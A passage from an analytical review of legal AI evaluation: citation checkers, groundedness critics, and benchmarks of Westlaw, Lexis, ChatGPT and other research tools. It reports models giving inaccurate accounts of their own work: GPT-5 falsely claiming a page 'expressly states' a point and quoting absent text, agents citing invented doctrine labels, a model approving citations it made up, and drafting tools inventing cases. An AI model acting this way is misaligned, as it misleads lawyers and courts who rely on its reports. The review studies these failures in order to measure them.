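The method needs long texts. On TruthfulQA, a set of short general questions, it scored 0.42, worse than chance, because most of the graphs were empty or nearly so. Convoluted clauses also cause errors. On an extended set of leases, the AUC fell to 0.85 because the extractor missed entities, which lowered the scores of good answers.

Noël and colleagues describe an answer as provably grounded if its graph fits entirely inside the source graph. The proof covers only the graphs, so if the extractor drops "unless the landlord objects" from a clause, an answer that omits this condition will still fit.

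### A drafter and a separate critic

The methods so far check finished answers from another system, whereas Qian and colleagues built the check into GANDR, the system behind the marketing-contract example. A drafter receives eight retrieved passages and writes an answer in five labelled parts: conclusion, rule, explanation, application and conclusion again. A critic then checks each claim against its cited passage. It receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the drafter's reasoning, which could influence the check. The critic and the drafter run on the same model, however, so they may miss the same errors.

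The test set has 185 questions from existing legal benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer reached the right conclusion. A program then applied the "strict" test described earlier, which also requires every citation to match a retrieved passage. All six systems in the table used the same Nemotron model to write their answers.

| System | Right conclusion | Strict score | Strict score, ignoring citation format |
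|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 57.3% | 38.4% | 56.2% |
| Five-part format in a single call, with a self-check list | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain prompting with a better search | 60.5% | 43.2% | 60.0% |
| A researcher agent and a writer agent | 58.4% | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| One model that drafts, reviews and rewrites | 51.4% | 21.6% | 38.4% |
| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% | 71.9% |

Passing the strict test does not mean that the passage supports the claim, and a malformed citation marker counts as a failure. Plain prompting lost almost 19 points under this test but regained nearly all of them when the researchers accepted square brackets and other formatting errors. The two multi-step systems recovered much less. In one, the researcher agent made up labels for legal doctrines and the writer agent cited them as if they were passages. In the other, the model added subsection numbers to real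 labels and then approved them in its own review.

GANDR's 11-point strict lead over the five-part single call must come from the drafting stage, not the critic. In 912 of 925 runs the system released the first draft, because release depends only on format, not on the critic's verdict. The other 13 runs used up all three rounds and ended with a failure notice, so no rewrite ever turned a failing draft into a passing one. The main difference at the drafting stage is that GANDR's prompt leaves out the self-check list. With GPT-5.4 as the writer, the lead shrank to about three points, 80.0% against 76.8%.

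The critic adds a record of which claims need attention. On the 131 claims where two law-trained annotators agreed, it separated adequate from inadequate support with an F1 of 0.84. When choosing among four labels (supported, partial, unsupported, miscited), it matched the annotators only 46% of the time, while they had matched each other on 88.5% of the original 148 claims.

The F1 score probably makes the critic look safer than it is. The researchers sampled equal numbers of claims from each of the critic's four labels, so three-quarters of the sample were claims it had flagged. The published rates imply that the critic passed 35 of the 131 claims as supported and that the annotators found 11 of those inadequate. If most claims in ordinary use were labelled "supported" and a similar proportion of those were inadequate, the critic would miss a much larger share of the bad claims than the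 12% it missed in the test. The annotators also judged only the claims that the critic had extracted, so the test could not show which claims it had failed to extract.

### Missing support and the models of 2026

Newer models are good at spotting a claim that conflicts with its source, but they do less well when the source doesn't address the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court and asked them to judge 3,396 short claims of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation. Some claims were supported by the decision, some contradicted it, and some added a detail or precedent that wasn't in it.

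The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, although it had helped build the test. On average, the seven models passed 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of those with no support. Part of the gap comes from an older model, Llama 3.3, which passed nearly half of the unsupported claims. Without it, the averages are roughly 4% and 10%. Unsupported claims are harder to catch because the model has to check the whole decision without filling gaps from memory, whereas a single sentence can reveal a contradiction.

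Many of the models passed a claim that an appeal concerned a driver who left the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The decision mentions only a violation of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)". That section does cover leaving the scene of such an accident, so the claim is true, but Demir and Canbaz count the models' verdict as an error, which it is by the strict standard of their test. A lawyer would probably accept the description, since the section number leads straight to the statute. But a checker that relies on outside knowledge of a statute could also approve a description based on a version that the legislature has since changed.

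The models of late 2026 show no clear improvement over their predecessors. In the ContractNLI test by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on the 30 repeated statements ranged from 76% for GPT-6 Astra to 87% for Claude Sonnet 5, and the small Qwen-3.5-4B scored 78%. Thirty statements are too few to rank the models, but a checker that is wrong on even 13% of simple statements about a short contract would give many wrong verdicts over a long answer.

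The choice of judge can also change a product's reported score. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, describe a tool that answers residents' questions about data centers from public records and other documents. In a small benchmark, the retrieved evidence supported 126 of the tool's 128 factual claims, or 98.4%, but a stricter judge put the figure at 90.6%. A vendor's groundedness figure therefore means little unless the vendor says who or what judged the claims.

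Whether a score counts claims or answers matters as much as the choice of judge. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) recounted their earlier GDPR results by answer as well as by claim. With GPT-5 and keyword search, only 1.5% of the claims in an average answer lacked support, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. These figures are consistent, because the answers averaged 18 claims, and an answer of that length would have about a 24% chance of containing an unsupported claim if each claim had a 1.5% chance of lacking support.

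Das and colleagues also give "strict" rates that count only claims the evidence contradicts. Some of these can't be right as defined. On the Luxembourg civil code, they report that the same system has contradicted claims in 16.6% of its answers but unsupported or contradicted claims in only 8.3%, a category that should include every answer with a contradicted claim. The 20.1% figure does not have this problem, and it also matches the paper's count of affected answers.

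### Acting on a warning

Requiring a system to correct flagged claims automatically can make its answers worse. Qian and colleagues changed GANDR's release rule so that a draft had to be rewritten unless the critic verified 95% of its claims. The strict score fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. The critic flagged claims in nearly every draft, presumably many of them by mistake, and the answers got worse with each rewrite. Of the runs, 92.7% ended with a failure notice.

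The opposite mistake is to reject good corrections. *RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that answers questions about nondisclosure agreements and then tries to repair its answers by fetching or removing passages. Its rule for accepting changes left about 77% of the available repairs unused. After the researchers revised the system, the rate at which it turned right answers into wrong ones fell from 5.3% to 0.9%, and its accuracy was 3.6 points above that of a simple keyword-search version. They had to trace each decision separately to find the problem, because a system that repairs ten answers and spoils ten others has the same overall accuracy as one that changes none.

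## Machine checks of citations against the cited cases

A lawyer who receives the other side's brief has citations to check but no retrieved passages to compare them with. A checker therefore has to start from each citation, find the case, turn to the cited page and decide whether it supports the sentence. Lawyers may have a growing reason to check briefs they did not write. Verma points to *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which a California appeals court sanctioned a lawyer for fabricated citations but refused to award any of the sanction money to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

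Two studies from 2026 test different parts of citation checking. Verma gives a model the cited page and asks it only to judge the citation, while Liu and colleagues give a model an excerpt from a brief and have it find the cases itself.

### Right case, wrong page

Verma took about 2,000 citations from federal court opinions and several hundred from Supreme Court briefs, assumed they were correct, and then corrupted copies of them in three ways. The model received the paragraph with one citation marked and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation named no page. It had to answer yes or no and give a reason. The table shows the range of results across 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

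| What Verma changed | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped in a case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Swapped in another case cited nearby | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Kept the case but changed the page number | 37–61% | 52–83% |

One of the altered citations supports the securities law rule that a court must read a company's statements in context. The court had quoted page 364 of a decision about bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, and Verma changed the page number to 371. Page 371 describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and supported its verdict with a quotation that is not on that page.

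In about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 missed, its explanation falsely claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something. These explanations are worse than a bare "yes", because a lawyer in a hurry may take them as proof that the model has read the page. When GPT-5 missed an error and the paragraph contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search that allowed for brackets and omitted words would have exposed most of these errors.

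Catching more errors often meant rejecting more good citations. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 4.1% of valid citations, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and wrongly flagged 34.9%. A program that flagged citations at random would flag wrong and valid ones at equal rates, so much of GPT-4o's catch rate came from a tendency to flag citations whether or not they were valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro balanced the two better, catching 56.3% and wrongly flagging 11.0%.

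Verma then wrote a stricter prompt with instructions to confirm that any quoted words appear on the cited page, to judge that page rather than the whole case, and not to accept a citation merely because the topic matches. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. The table gives the results for court opinions before and after this change.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged |
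|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% → 77.5% | 34.9% → 49.3% |

Verma concludes that the prompt makes models more sceptical overall, not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms tripled, but it understates the improvement in Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages while its false alarms rose by one point. In briefs, it caught 23 points more, and false alarms rose by less than two. Extended reasoning also improved both rates. With the original prompt, it raised the share of wrong pages that GPT-5.4 caught in court opinions from 48.5% to 59.8% and lowered false alarms from 15.6% to 13.1%.

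Every model did better on briefs than on court opinions. Verma suggests that briefs make narrower claims, so a wrong page is easier to notice, but did not test this. The briefs contained at most 145 citations with a page number, so small differences between models on briefs mean little.

In practice, a citation that is off by a few pages is a minor fault, because a patient reader will find the right passage. The test matters as a stand-in, though only that, for a more serious error: citing a real case on the right subject that does not support the point. Verma also tried a few dozen examples in which the replacement was a case that the original authority had distinguished or criticised. Verma suggests that these may be harder to catch than wrong pages, but every model caught at least two-thirds of them.

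### Whether the wrong pages were really wrong

Verma's scoring treats every citation with a changed page number as bad. But courts repeat themselves, and the text three pages later may make the same point. The scoring would then count a miss when a model correctly accepted the citation.

To test the assumption, three legal analysts judged a sample of 23 citations from each collection without seeing the intended labels. On average, they agreed with the labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs, though one analyst agreed only 77% of the time for opinions and 70% for briefs. The samples are too small to estimate how many of the altered pages still support the claim. The paper is also unclear about which errors the analysts saw. It says that most of the citations from briefs that all three analysts judged were swaps with a nearby case, but elsewhere it says that this kind of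 error could not be created for briefs.

The analysts also had the whole cited case, while the models were given only the cited page. An analyst who found the point elsewhere in the case might have approved a citation that the page alone did not support. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from this difference rather than from bad labels.

In 92% of GPT-5's misses with a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page. In the other 8% they were, so GPT-5 was probably right to accept the citation.

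Even a fairly high rate of bad labels would not explain the results. If 12% of the "wrong" pages in court opinions did support the claim, and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning accepted all of them, its score would rise from 59.8% to 68%, and it would still have missed about a third of the real errors.

The labels for valid citations are uncertain too, because judges and lawyers make mistakes. Liu and colleagues examined the apparent false alarms in their study and found more than ten errors that lawyers had made before language models came into use. One brief cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision when the passage was on page 68. Some of the models' apparent false alarms in Verma's test may also have been real errors.

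### Checkers that look up the case

Liu and colleagues' test set, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers put errors into half of them. The other 300 are the case summaries by older language models described earlier. About a quarter of the set's 4,499 citations are bad.

Their main checker is an agent, a model that can take a series of actions before it answers. It lists every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt, then marks each one correct, hallucinated or pending as it works. It can take up to 30 steps, in which it can look up a citation on CourtListener, open the opinion, search within it or search the web.

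In one excerpt, the agent had to check *Walters v. Benedict College*, which the brief cited by its Westlaw number. CourtListener had no record of the number. A web search turned up a federal court document that cited the same case by the same number, so the agent accepted that the case was real.

Using GPT-5, the agent caught 82.8% of the errors, but only 47.6% of its warnings were right, for an F1 score of 60.5%. Without search tools, GPT-5 caught 63.1% of the errors. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in either study, used similar search tools through Anthropic's Claude Code. It caught fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its warnings were right, so its F1 score was higher, at 68.8%. The two models ran in different software, which may explain part of the difference in their results. Stronger models have since been released.

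The table breaks down the share of errors caught.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 agent | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Cited a series of law reports that does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched case name | Joined one case's name to another's citation | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong pinpoint | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same case | 53% | 4% |
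| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95% | 72% |
| Misrepresented content | Altered the stated holding, or used an older model's false summary | 83% | 66% |

The perfect score on nonexistent citations is less impressive than it looks because a citation such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" names a fourth series of the *California Reporter* that no publisher has issued, whereas the fake cases in *Mata* named real series. The invented *Varghese* decision would count as a mismatched name here because its page reference belonged to another case, and GPT-5 caught all of the mismatched names too.

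The results on misquotations are the most encouraging for practising lawyers. The altered quotations kept the original meaning, so a checker had to compare the exact text. In one, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". Sixteen of the 21 errors in the *Fletcher* brief were fabricated quotations, and a checker like this would probably have found many of them before the lawyer filed the brief.

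The score for misrepresented content depends heavily on one source. Of the 416 examples in the full set, 258 are false summaries by the older models. Because 86% of all the summaries by those models are false, a checker that rejected every one would do well on them. For the remaining examples, another language model altered the holdings. Verma had tried a similar method and abandoned it because the model often changed text that belonged to a different citation. A senior member of the team reviewed 40 misrepresentation labels and agreed with 95% of them.

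The pinpoint figure is the least certain. The test portion contained only about 53 wrong pinpoints. The paper's introduction also lists GPT-5's score as 18% on wrong pinpoints instead of 53%, and 83% on misquotations instead of 95%. Both lower figures appear in a May 2026 draft by Liu and colleagues, so the introduction may be out of date.

Some of the agent's misses came from using its steps poorly. It reached the 30-step limit on more than a third of the excerpts, although half of them had no more than two citations. It often repeated failed searches instead of treating the failure as a sign that the case or quotation might be false. Running out of steps caused a quarter of the misses the researchers examined, and another fifth came from faults such as stopping before it had checked every citation. These faults would matter more in a full brief. The longest one the researchers collected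 had 193 pages and over 1,000 citations.

### How often drafting tools invent citations

A checker's usefulness depends on how common bad citations are, so Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT produces them. They collected court filings with AI errors and worked backwards to 92 prompts that might have produced such documents. One was a request for an objection on behalf of a woman after a judge refused to let her sue without paying court fees. They gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations on CourtListener and Westlaw.

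The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. For example, a model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at volume 995, page 348 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, but the case at that reference is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models failed this test. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. For briefs with 20 citations each, the GPT-4o rate means an average of about one bad citation in every four briefs, and the GPT-5.1 rate means slightly more than one in every brief.

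The test detects only the crudest errors. A real case with the right name passes even if the brief contains an invented quotation from it or states the opposite of its holding. The true rate of bad citations must therefore be higher than the measured rate, and the test can't show whether the subtler errors rose or fell. It also covers only one company's free default models, the latest of which is now a year old.

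Part of the rise may come from more ambitious drafting. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations per case, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. Newer models also put more citations in each document. Lesser-known cases can suit an argument better, but they take longer to verify, and a model is more likely to get their details wrong.

On a separate benchmark, LegalCiteBench, the best of 21 models scored 6.8 out of 100 when it had to supply a particular citation from memory, according to Phala, a cloud-computing company whose researchers worked on the benchmark. The best scores were 75.6 for finding errors in citations and 96.1 for verifying and correcting cases. A model that writes a brief can choose cases it knows, so the low recall score doesn't contradict the drafting test. But it suggests that a system should look up every reference instead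 of letting the model write one from memory.

### What false alarms cost

Like the Thomson Reuters test, LePhantomCite makes a checker look more useful than it would be where bad citations are rarer, because a quarter of the benchmark's citations are bad. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 citations, of which only 20 (2%) are bad. At the rates implied by the benchmark, the GPT-5 agent would wrongly flag about 30% of the good citations and Claude Opus 4.8 about 6%. The table assumes that each warning concerns a different citation and takes ten minutes to investigate.

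| Method | Bad citations found | Bad citations missed | False alarms | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the GPT-5 agent's warnings | 17 | 3 | 292 | 51 hours |
| Review Claude Opus 4.8's warnings | 13 | 7 | 63 | 13 hours |
| Check every citation by hand | 20 | 0 | 0 | 167 hours |

Only one in 18 of the GPT-5 agent's warnings would be right, compared with nearly half in the benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.8, one in six would be right. The GPT-5 agent would still save about two-thirds of the work of checking everything, but only if the reviewer checked the 300th warning as carefully as the first.

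The best method depends on who is checking. A law clerk who screens filings for a judge would otherwise have time to check only a few citations, so finding 13 bad ones in 13 hours is worthwhile. A lawyer about to sign a brief has to make a reasonable inquiry into its legal contentions and can't rely on a clean report from a program that misses seven in 20 errors. Lawyers in that position can use the program mainly as a second check on their own reading.

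### Paywalls and missing page numbers

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all. PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues cite commercial prices of up to $100 a search. CourtListener is free but incomplete. It could not find about 10% of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, most of which used a Westlaw or Lexis number. CourtListener also has no information on whether a case is still good law.

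These gaps can make a correct citation look fake. About 130 correct citations in the test portion of LePhantomCite were missing from CourtListener. The worst checker flagged two-thirds of them, the GPT-5 agent about a quarter, and Claude Opus 4.8 11%. A person without a lawyer could find it hard to rebut a false accusation of inventing a case, since the proof may be behind a paywall. But the missing citations account for only about a tenth of the GPT-5 agent's false alarms, so complete access would not by itself make its warnings reliable.

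Page numbers are a separate problem because free copies of cases often leave out the official numbering, which comes from the commercial publishers' editions. In one brief, the GPT-5 agent checked a citation to *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a Supreme Court decision cited for two short quotations. The agent found both quotations in CourtListener's copy but could not confirm their pages because the copy had no page markers. Near the end of its 30 steps, the agent found other documents online that gave page numbers, and it did not flag the citation.

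In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute GPT-5's 18% score on pinpoints to this lack of access rather than to the model's ability. Verma's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Verma gave GPT-5 the text of the cited page, so the model didn't need page numbers, but it still missed 44.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Free page numbers would let a checker find the cited page, but it would still have to judge whether the page supports the claim.

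Canada has gone further in opening up its case law. CanLII, a free database run by a nonprofit, covers every Canadian jurisdiction and is largely complete for decisions after 2001. An Ontario tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". However, CanLII does not allow automated agents to use the database, so a person has to do the search.

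## What lawyers found when they graded legal research tools

To measure how often a complete research product gives lawyers bad answers, researchers have to ask it questions and compare its answers with the law. Checks on passages and citations don't show this. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested two tools that survey the statutes of all fifty American states at once. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 64% of the questions correctly, and Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys answered 58% correctly.

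### A test of fifty-state surveys

The test had 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. The answer key came from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor take about six months to compile. The researchers also tested STARA, a statutory research system that some of them had helped to build.

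In the table, precision is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the laws in the key that the tool found.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The commercial tools did poorly. Judging from the error counts for Westlaw's tool and STARA, the right answer was "yes" for about 40% of the questions. A program that always answered "no" would therefore have scored about 60%, slightly more than Westlaw's tool.

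Most of the errors by Westlaw's tool were false positives. For example, it answered that Alaska may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, but the provisions it cited, on food stamp recovery and child support, grant no such power. The answer was both false and misgrounded, and a lawyer could have discovered this by reading the cited statutes. Lexis+ AI mostly erred by omitting states that do allow the deduction, such as Alabama. Checking the citations would not reveal an omission, because the missing state has no citation.

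Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. On a set of 24 questions, half of its answers changed when they asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. The missing background may have led it to get some answers wrong, though customers have the same limit.

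The key marked 181 of STARA's "yes" answers as wrong, but 135 of them were right, and the government's lawyers had missed the laws. The researchers could establish this because STARA cites the statute behind each "yes". They corrected only STARA's score, so its 92% is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores. A corrected key would probably raise the score of Westlaw's tool, which answers "yes" to most questions, and lower that of Lexis+ AI, which would have missed even more laws.

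The test covers one field of law and measures accuracy, so a correct "yes" is marked right even if the cited statute does not support it. The fullest published evidence on groundedness in the Westlaw and Lexis tools is older.

### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested the products available in spring 2024, when Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research appeared to run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The results are dated, but the method is still worth knowing because it measures legal groundedness as well as accuracy.

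The 202 questions fell into four groups:

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful-death suit against an airline after a crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case holds that absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels is theft? |
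| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in *Candela Laser Corp. v. Cynosure*? |

Forty questions came unchanged from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course, and the team wrote or adapted the rest. They publicly registered the list on March 22, 2024, before running any of the questions except one about abortion, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the ones the tools got wrong. They reworded a few questions during the test to get fuller answers, but the hallucination rates were substantially the same without those questions.

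Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth then regraded a sample of 48, using only the written instructions and without seeing the first grades. The two sets of labels matched 85.4% of the time, or on 41 of the 48 answers. Some matches would happen by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

- **Kappa** = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

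Kappa is 0 if graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.77, which implies that graders would agree about 37% of the time by chance. That is good agreement for deciding whether a judgment supports a claim. But a second trained person would still have disagreed with about one label in seven, so a difference of two or three points between products would be weak evidence that one is better.

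The labels follow the coding scheme described earlier, so the hallucinated answers include true ones with bad citations. The table's last column excludes incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19–20% | 62% | About 18% | About 47% |

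The team also tested GPT-4 without access to any documents, telling it to cite case law and avoid hedging. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three commercial tools. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI gave direct answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Ask Practical Law AI had almost as low an overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often failed to answer. Its library consists of practice articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers and lacks the cases and statutes that the other two tools can search. For the airline question, which depends on negligence law, it found articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. It also refused nearly all of the false-premise questions. A narrow library can therefore lower a tool's overall hallucination rate while making it much less useful.

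Answer length affects the scores too. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A single false statement makes a whole answer count as hallucinated, so longer answers have more chances to fail. As a rough estimate, if errors occurred at a constant rate per word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate among complete answers from 21% to about 31%. That is still well below Westlaw's 44%, so length probably explains only part of the gap.

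The tools did best on questions that contained a false premise, which Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected. Errors were slightly more common on questions about a particular place or time, but they were also frequent on ordinary research questions, including those from the bar exam, so a lawyer could not have avoided them by using the tools only for routine work.

### Objections to the Stanford test

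The initial evaluation covered Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research, Westlaw's main research tool. Magesh and colleagues had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research three times, but the company refused each time and granted access only after they had released their first results. Testing Practical Law instead looks unfair to Thomson Reuters, since a library of practice articles is a poor place to look for the holding of a case. Magesh and colleagues reply that the company markets Practical Law for general legal research.

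The team ran the same questions on Westlaw's tool between May 23 and 27, 2024. Its hallucination rate was nearly twice that of the other two products, so the original choice had, if anything, made Thomson Reuters look better. While adding these results, the team rechecked every answer it had labelled as hallucinated, and the figures barely changed.

The mix of questions is a more serious limitation. The team deliberately chose hard questions, including many on circuit splits and overruled cases, and lawyers may ask easier ones. Magesh and colleagues agree that their figures do not estimate how often the tools fail in daily use, and say that only the companies know what their customers ask. They say they wanted to test whether RAG had solved the problem, as sellers claimed. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive had said that RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero".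 The tool's 33% hallucination rate on hard but realistic questions refutes that claim, but a law firm cannot assume the same rate for its own work.

The sample was also small, at 202 questions, so chance alone could move each overall rate by about five to seven percentage points in either direction. Westlaw's hallucination rate is too far above the others to attribute to chance, but the results don't show which of the other two tools has the lower rate.

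Thomson Reuters has since published results from its own test, CoCoBench. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reports that experienced attorneys graded the company's newer product, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 long assignments. One was to write a memo on possible defences for a client who had received an antitrust complaint. The company estimates that an average task would take a lawyer six hours, and the product finished each in under eight minutes. The attorneys preferred its work to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

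That is an impressive result for a machine if the comparison was fair, but it is weak evidence of groundedness, because a memo can be better than an expert's overall and still cite a case that does not support the point. The test does check for this problem, distinguishing between a passage that partly supports a reasonable inference and a claim whose real support is in a different authority. But Alexander, the Thomson Reuters vice president responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, gives no rates for either and no scores for competing products.

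Preference is a weak measure of reliability, even when the evaluators have no product to sell. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how lawyers can justify relying on AI, makes this criticism of a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to answers by other professors. The paper adds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and that each evaluation covers only particular tools on particular tasks.

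Users still report the problem that Magesh and colleagues measured. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools write text that sounds reasonable but often cite cases for principles the cases do not contain. In the defender's example, a question about temporary insanity in Missouri, the cited case did not say what the tool claimed. In October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, a federal court considered filings by someone who admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for legal propositions without checking them. Reports like these show that misgrounded answers still reach users, but not how often.

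### The Vals AI comparison with lawyers

None of these tests shows whether a lawyer working without AI would have done better. *VLAIR*, a study published in October 2025 by the benchmarking company Vals AI, made that comparison. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss contributed 200 research questions, with model answers and the sources they expected. Vals AI later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction.

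In July 2025, the company put the questions to ChatGPT and to three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked any score of zero.

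Each answer received marks on three criteria. Accuracy (whether the substance is correct) counted for 50%, authoritativeness (the quality of the citations) for 40%, and appropriateness (whether the answer is clear enough to send to a colleague or client) for 10%. The scores below come from the report, from Vals AI's product pages on *Counsel Stack*, *Alexi* and *Midpage* (all 2025), and, for ChatGPT, from Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025).

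| | Accuracy | Authoritativeness | Appropriateness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% | 77% | 71% | 78% |
| Alexi | 80% | 75% | 70% | 77% |
| Midpage | 78% | 74% | 70% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% | 67% | 74% |
| Lawyers | 71% | 68% | 60% | 69% |

ChatGPT matched the specialist products on accuracy but did worse on citations. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer listed three, but Colorado's law expired on July 1, 2025, around the time of the test. ChatGPT correctly identified the two states whose laws were still in force, while none of the specialist products found all three states. ChatGPT's answer was therefore more accurate, but it cited only an article and no statute, which left a lawyer with nothing to cite to a court.

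That question was one of 14 that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on those questions averaged 14 points lower than on the rest, although ChatGPT's did not fall. The drop fits the poor results on fifty-state surveys in Afane and colleagues' test, which used different products.

The largest sellers are missing from the table. LawNext's *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex withdrew its product, Vincent AI, before publication. A vLex spokesperson said the benchmark did not suit enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any company withdraw before the results appear, so a company with a bad score can keep it unpublished. The published scores may therefore be better than those of legal research products in general. At least one of the participating companies is also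 a Vals AI customer.

The lawyers' scores may understate what lawyers can do. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that the lawyers apparently had no strong incentive to spend long on each question, and no supervising partner to send weak work back. Vals AI also thinks their short answers lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answers. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, which suggests they were less often completely wrong. They also understood some questions better. When asked about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker in California, the lawyers recognised that the question was about securities and got full marks, while some of the AI products took it to be about real estate.

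Some of the report's comparisons are inconsistent. Vals AI says the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, their average margin was nine points. Those margins would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, but the totals in the table put them only five to nine points ahead. The totals are the safer figures because they follow from the scores on the three criteria.

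### Why the Vals AI and Stanford scores don't compare

Counsel Stack's 77% for "authoritativeness" is an average of marks from 0 to 3, not the share of its answers that had proper legal support. An answer gets 3 if it includes the citations in the model answer. It gets 2 if its sources are relevant and valid but weaker, which under the grading instructions includes amended or superseded law. It gets 1 if it has some of the expected citations but also includes bad ones or leaves a claim without a needed source. It gets 0 if it has no citations, or none that help.

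The table shows how the two schemes would probably treat the same answers.

| Answer | Vals AI authoritativeness | Stanford label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, cites the expected statute | 3 | Accurate |
| Correct, cites a sound case from a lower court than expected | 2 | Accurate |
| Correct, cites a superseded law | 2 | Hallucinated |
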